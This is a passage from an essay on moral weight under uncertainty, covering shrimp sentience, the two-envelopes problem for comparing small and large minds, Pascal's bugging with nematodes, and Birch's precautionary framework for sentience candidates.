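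Suppose two tanks of 1,000 animals each are about to undergo a painful procedure, and there is only enough anaesthetic for one tank. The animals in the left tank have a 1 per cent chance of feeling the pain as strongly as humans would, at 1 unit each, and otherwise feel nothing. The animals in the right tank will certainly feel pain, but only 0.01 units each. The expected suffering is 10 units in each tank, just as the possibly sentient and the half-sentient shrimps had the same expected total.

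The animals in the left tank belong to one species, so presumably either all of them feel the pain or none does. The procedure therefore causes either 1,000 units of suffering or none, and the risk doesn't average out over the large number of animals.

A risk-averse person would care which tank gets the anaesthetic, but her choice would depend on what she wants to avoid. If she mainly wants to avoid wasting her efforts, she might value preventing *x* units of suffering at √*x*. Treating the tank on the right is then worth 3.16 and treating the one on the left only 0.32 on average, so she treats the one on the right. If she mainly wants to avoid disasters, she might count *x* units of suffering as *x*² units of badness. The expected badness is then 10,000 in the left tank and 100 in the right, so she treats the left.

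By calling penaeid shrimps quasi-sentient, Veit in effect moves them from the left tank to the right. Better evidence should push our confidence towards 0 or 1 if it is middling because we lack evidence, but if shrimps are sentient to a middling degree, it should leave our estimate of that degree in the middle. Veit expects the lists of criteria for sentience to grow longer and more fine-grained, and doubts that a single test will ever replace them.

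### Whether they feel, or how much

Buhler (2026), in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, argues that people who want to put small animals first rely too much on evidence that those animals are sentient. Someone could be certain that shrimps feel pain and still think they feel too little for their numbers to make up the difference. He thinks the debate should focus on welfare ranges, and that people who put larger animals first face the same burden of proof.

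Derek Shiller, who worked on Rethink Priorities' estimates, replied under the post that a reasonable chance of a substantial welfare range is enough if there is no strong evidence against it. A 10 per cent chance that a shrimp has a tenth of the human range gives it an expected range of at least 1 per cent of the human one. In his view, a shrimp's small brain makes it much more likely that it feels nothing, but not much more likely that it has only small feelings. This makes sense if a pain's strength depends on its role in the animal's mind, such as how much of the animal's attention it takes up. If pain is more like weight or electric charge, a small brain probably has less of it.

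Buhler suspects that Shiller is treating all sentient creatures as equal by default. He thinks ignorance might instead justify suspending judgment, since we could just as well treat all cells as equal by default. Vasco Grilo raised a related worry, that people rarely assign a probability below a few per cent to any model they consider. If 60 per cent of seven-year-olds said that gravity weakens with the 2nd power of distance, 20 per cent said the 20th and 20 per cent said the 200th, their average answer would be 45.2, although the right answer is 2.

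Buhler is right that evidence of sentience doesn't by itself establish priority. But Shiller's argument requires only a modest chance of strong feeling, and no theory of pain is good enough to rule that out. They disagree mostly about what to believe before seeing the evidence, so more experiments on shrimps may not resolve the disagreement.

### Two envelopes

In a well-known puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, so switching seems to give you 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 times as much on average. By the same reasoning, you should then switch back. But if the envelopes contain $10 and $20, switching either gains $10 or loses $10. The mistake is to treat the amount in your envelope as a fixed unit, when it is $10 if you gain and $20 if you lose.

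Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* describes a similar problem for minds. Tomasik imagines that we can spare either one human or two elephants some pain, and uses an outdated estimate that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. Under equality weighting, the two elephants together count for twice as much as the human, and under proportional weighting, half as much. If we give each view a 50 per cent chance, the elephants are worth 1.25 times as much as the human when we measure in humans, but the human is worth 1.25 times as much as the elephants when we measure in elephants.

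The effect is much larger when we compare the 86,000 small minds with one human-sized mind that has the same total number of neurons. Suppose equality weighting has a 10 per cent chance of being right and proportional weighting has a 90 per cent chance. According to Grilo, Rethink Priorities' book also gives its equality model a weight of 10 per cent.

| | A human counts as 1 on both views | A small mind counts as 1 on both views |
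|---|---|---|
| Small minds, if equality is right | 86,000 | 86,000 |
| Small minds, if proportion is right | 1 | 86,000 |
| Human, if equality is right | 1 | 1 |
| Human, if proportion is right | 1 | 86,000 |
| Expected value of the small minds | 8,600.9 | 86,000 |
| Expected value of the human | 1 | 77,400.1 |
| Small minds relative to the human | about 8,601 | about 1.11 |

Both columns describe the same two views with the same probabilities. Each view still ranks the options as before, but the columns differ in how much is at stake if proportional weighting is right. When a human counts as 1, that view says there is only one unit on either side, so equality weighting dominates the average. When a small mind counts as 1, it says there are 86,000 units on either side. If we keep the equality figures fixed and multiply all the proportional figures in the left column by *c*, the ratio becomes

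(8,600 + 0.9*c*) / (0.1 + 0.9*c*)

Setting *c* to 1 gives 8,601, and setting it to 86,000 gives 1.11. Choosing a standard amounts to choosing *c*, and neither view determines what *c* should be.

The small minds score higher in both columns only because proportional weighting makes the two options equal. When the choice is between 10,000 small minds and one human, the small minds are worth about 1,000 humans if a human is the standard, but only about an eighth of a human if a small mind is. The two standards lead to opposite choices for any number of small minds between 10 and 77,400.

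Holden Karnofsky described the same problem in 2018 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He compared a view on which a chicken counts for at least 1 per cent as much as a human with one on which it counts for nothing. If value is measured in human lives, even a 10 per cent chance that the first view is true would justify spending a great deal on chickens. But a human might be worth an astronomical number of chickens if value is measured in chicken lives, so even a 10 per cent chance that the second view is true would justify favouring humans. He found it more intuitive to measure in human lives but knew of no clear principle for doing so.

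### Measuring from human experience

Tomasik argues that the problem has a solution if our uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose we care only about how many neurons fire each second in certain pleasure regions. We have measured a human at 1, and two elephants are equally likely to total 0.5 or 2. The elephants have an expected value of 1.25, and we can't reverse the argument because the human's value is known. Uncertainty between moral views is different, because multiplying all of one view's numbers by 1,000 changes none of its recommendations but makes it dominate the average across views.

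Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, uses this distinction to defend Rethink Priorities' estimates. Because the project counts only pleasure and pain, its models differ mostly on facts. We also know from experience how much a pricked finger hurts, and that doesn't depend on which model is right, so human feeling is a sensible fixed unit. St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, adds that learning that people have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion wouldn't make our pains any less bad. He compares finding strong feelings in animals to finding out that ice is water, which doesn't change the water we already knew about but means there is more water in the world than we thought.

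A commenter on Shiller's post objected that an intelligent alien could reason the same way. Suppose a human thinks an alien has a 25 per cent chance of having a tenth as many neurons as a human, a 50 per cent chance of having the same number and a 25 per cent chance of having ten times as many. If value is proportional to neuron count, the alien is worth 3.025 humans on average. An alien with the same uncertainty about us would conclude that a human is worth 3.025 aliens, so each would save the other's friend instead of its own. St. Jules accepts this kind of disagreement, because humans and aliens each know only what their own feelings are like. That reply is fair if the uncertainty is about how strongly each feels, but not if it is about neuron counts, which nobody learns through introspection.

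Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, imagined somebody who has forgotten what all feelings are like and plans to help an alien. Nothing she knows favours either species, so she accepts a penny to help a human instead. Then she feels something, adopts it as her unit and finds that the alien is worth more on average. She pays two pennies to switch back and has predictably lost one. Shiller answers that this works only if the alien remains equally likely to feel half or twice as strongly as she does, whatever she discovers about herself. For that to be true, she must have expected aliens to be capable of stronger feelings from the start, in which case she shouldn't have been indifferent. (She could also spread her expectations over infinitely many strengths, but that leads to predictable losses for other reasons.)

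Shiller's answer deals with the lost penny but also shows that knowing our own feelings isn't enough. We still need a reason to think bees have a 10 per cent chance of feeling as strongly as we do. If we have that reason, the human standard is reasonable and 8,601 is the right average for the 86,000 minds.

The human standard is harder to justify if the 90 per cent is confidence that a bee's feelings matter less, rather than that they are weaker. Shiller thinks we can still compare moral views that value the same thing for the same reasons. If two views agree about why a human's pain is bad and disagree only about bees, the human's pain could serve as a common unit. But if they agree about the bee's pain and disagree about whether humans deserve extra weight, the bee's pain would be the better unit. Someone who thinks, as Tomasik does, that there is no objective amount of suffering will find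 it hard to separate the factual question from the moral one.

### Dividing the money

Another proposal sets each view's best outcome to 1 and its worst to 0. In a choice between saving 10,000 small minds and saving one human, saving the human gets an expected score of 0.81 and saving the small minds gets 0.19. Tomasik objects that this rule would often favour selfishness. For example, a person might be unsure whether only her own welfare matters or every animal's does. She could raise her own welfare by a large share of its maximum, but could hardly change the total for all animals.

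He prefers to imagine a parliament in which each view's representatives control a share of his resources and can bargain with the others. In the 10,000-mind case, the representatives of equality weighting would spend their 10 per cent on the small minds, and those of proportional weighting would spend their 90 per cent on humans. In the 86,000-mind case, proportional weighting values the two options equally, so its representatives could agree to spend everything on the small minds. This avoids the need for a common unit, but someone must still decide how many seats each view gets, and the method isn't much help when what we are choosing can't be divided.

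Karnofsky's plan for Open Philanthropy was similar. He proposed dividing its money between worldviews, partly so that it wouldn't miss exceptional opportunities. In his example, a dollar spent on hens improves 1,000 chicken-years. If each chicken-year counts for 0.5 per cent of a human year, that is worth five human years, while a good charity for people improves one human year for $500. A chance then arises to improve two million human years for $1 million, or two years per dollar, which is a thousand times better than the good charity. Hens would still come first in a single ranking, but a budget reserved for people could pay for the new opportunity.

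### Tiny chances and vast numbers

We can still calculate a creature's expected welfare by multiplying the probability that it is sentient by the welfare it would have if it were. Tomasik accepts this as long as the uncertainty is factual. Sebo argues that we should take even very unlikely minds seriously. He thinks it would be rash to give microbes no chance of being sentient, because each of us has direct access only to our own mind and some theories of consciousness imply that microbes are conscious.

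Sebo recognises that this can make the beings least likely to have minds the most important. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a mugger promises to repay your $10 with larger and larger sums. If the promised sum grows faster than your doubt that the mugger will pay, you eventually have to hand over the money. Sebo calls the version with microbes "Pascal's bugging".

Nematodes show how much depends on the probability. Grilo puts their number in soil at 5 × 10^20. Suppose they have a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient and would each have a ten-thousandth of a human's welfare range. Their expected total range is

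5 × 10^20 × 0.000001 × 0.0001 = 50 billion humans

If the chance that nematodes are sentient is one in a million, their interests carry as much weight as those of about 50 billion humans, roughly six times the human population. If the chance is one in a billion, the total falls to 50 million humans, less than 1 per cent of the population. Nobody can tell which of these chances is closer to the truth, yet nematodes' interests come first under one and humans' under the other.

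Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept Pascal's bugging in principle, for much the same reasons that he accepts putting large populations of ants ahead of humans. He also mentions the option of ignoring extremely small probabilities. But if we ignored chances below one in a million, a slight change in the evidence could turn nematodes from irrelevant into the main concern of ethics. He adds that in practice we may know too little about microbes to help them. That would excuse us from acting only if we knew nothing at all, because with enough microbes, even a little knowledge could decide what we should do.

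### Precautions without a total

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes a way to make policy without adding up expected welfare. He calls a creature a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it is sentient and is sufficient to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and adult insects qualify. Nematodes, spiders, insect larvae and the group that includes penaeid shrimps don't yet, but he considers them priorities for further research. He advises against using brain size to decide how much protection an animal gets.

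When our actions might make a candidate suffer, we have to consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risk. A panel of citizens could discuss whether a proposed measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. For example, Birch thinks a ban on boiling candidates alive without stunning them first would be proportionate. A panel could agree with him without deciding whether a crab's pain is half as bad as a person's or a thousandth as bad.

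This approach avoids Pascal's bugging because a huge population can't turn a remote possibility into a realistic one. It still needs a cut-off. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues say in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that such frameworks help us decide when a risk exceeds the threshold for action. But a sharp cut-off is less of a problem here, because a species that becomes a candidate gets a discussion about precautions. In Sebo's sum, a species that passes the cut-off might immediately outweigh everyone else.

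Zebrafish larvae show why different levels of protection can be useful. European Union law doesn't protect them in research until they can feed independently, about five days after fertilisation. *Zebrafish as an Integrative Model for Central Nervous System Research* says that younger larvae withdraw from harmful stimuli, but probably without emotional experience, because their forebrains are immature. A veterinary surgeon quoted in *Becoming Legal Animals* doubted that a fish feels very different from one day to the next.

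In *Degrees of sentience?*, Birch (2018) describes two reasonable reactions to the larvae. If they are sentient, we should protect them in some way, but if they can detect harmful stimuli, it also seems right to use them in experiments instead of adults. He concludes that only a framework that protects animals in proportion to their degree of sentience can reconcile these reactions.

That conclusion seems too strong, because differences in evidence could justify different levels of protection even if sentience has no degrees. Suppose an adult zebrafish has a 90 per cent chance of being sentient, a larva has a 9 per cent chance, and both would feel an injury equally strongly if they were sentient. Replacing an adult with a larva would then reduce expected suffering by 90 per cent, but the remaining risk would still be a reason to give the larva pain relief. Birch's later framework can support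 the same policy, since it treats adult vertebrates as candidates for sentience and recommends more research on larvae.

Precautions are less useful for choosing between 86,000 small minds and one large one. As a precaution, we can refuse to create minds that might suffer badly unless we have safeguards, and we may need more safeguards if we create more minds. But if all the minds would probably be happy, there may be no suffering to guard against, and a panel would still have to decide whether many small pleasures were worth more than fewer large ones.
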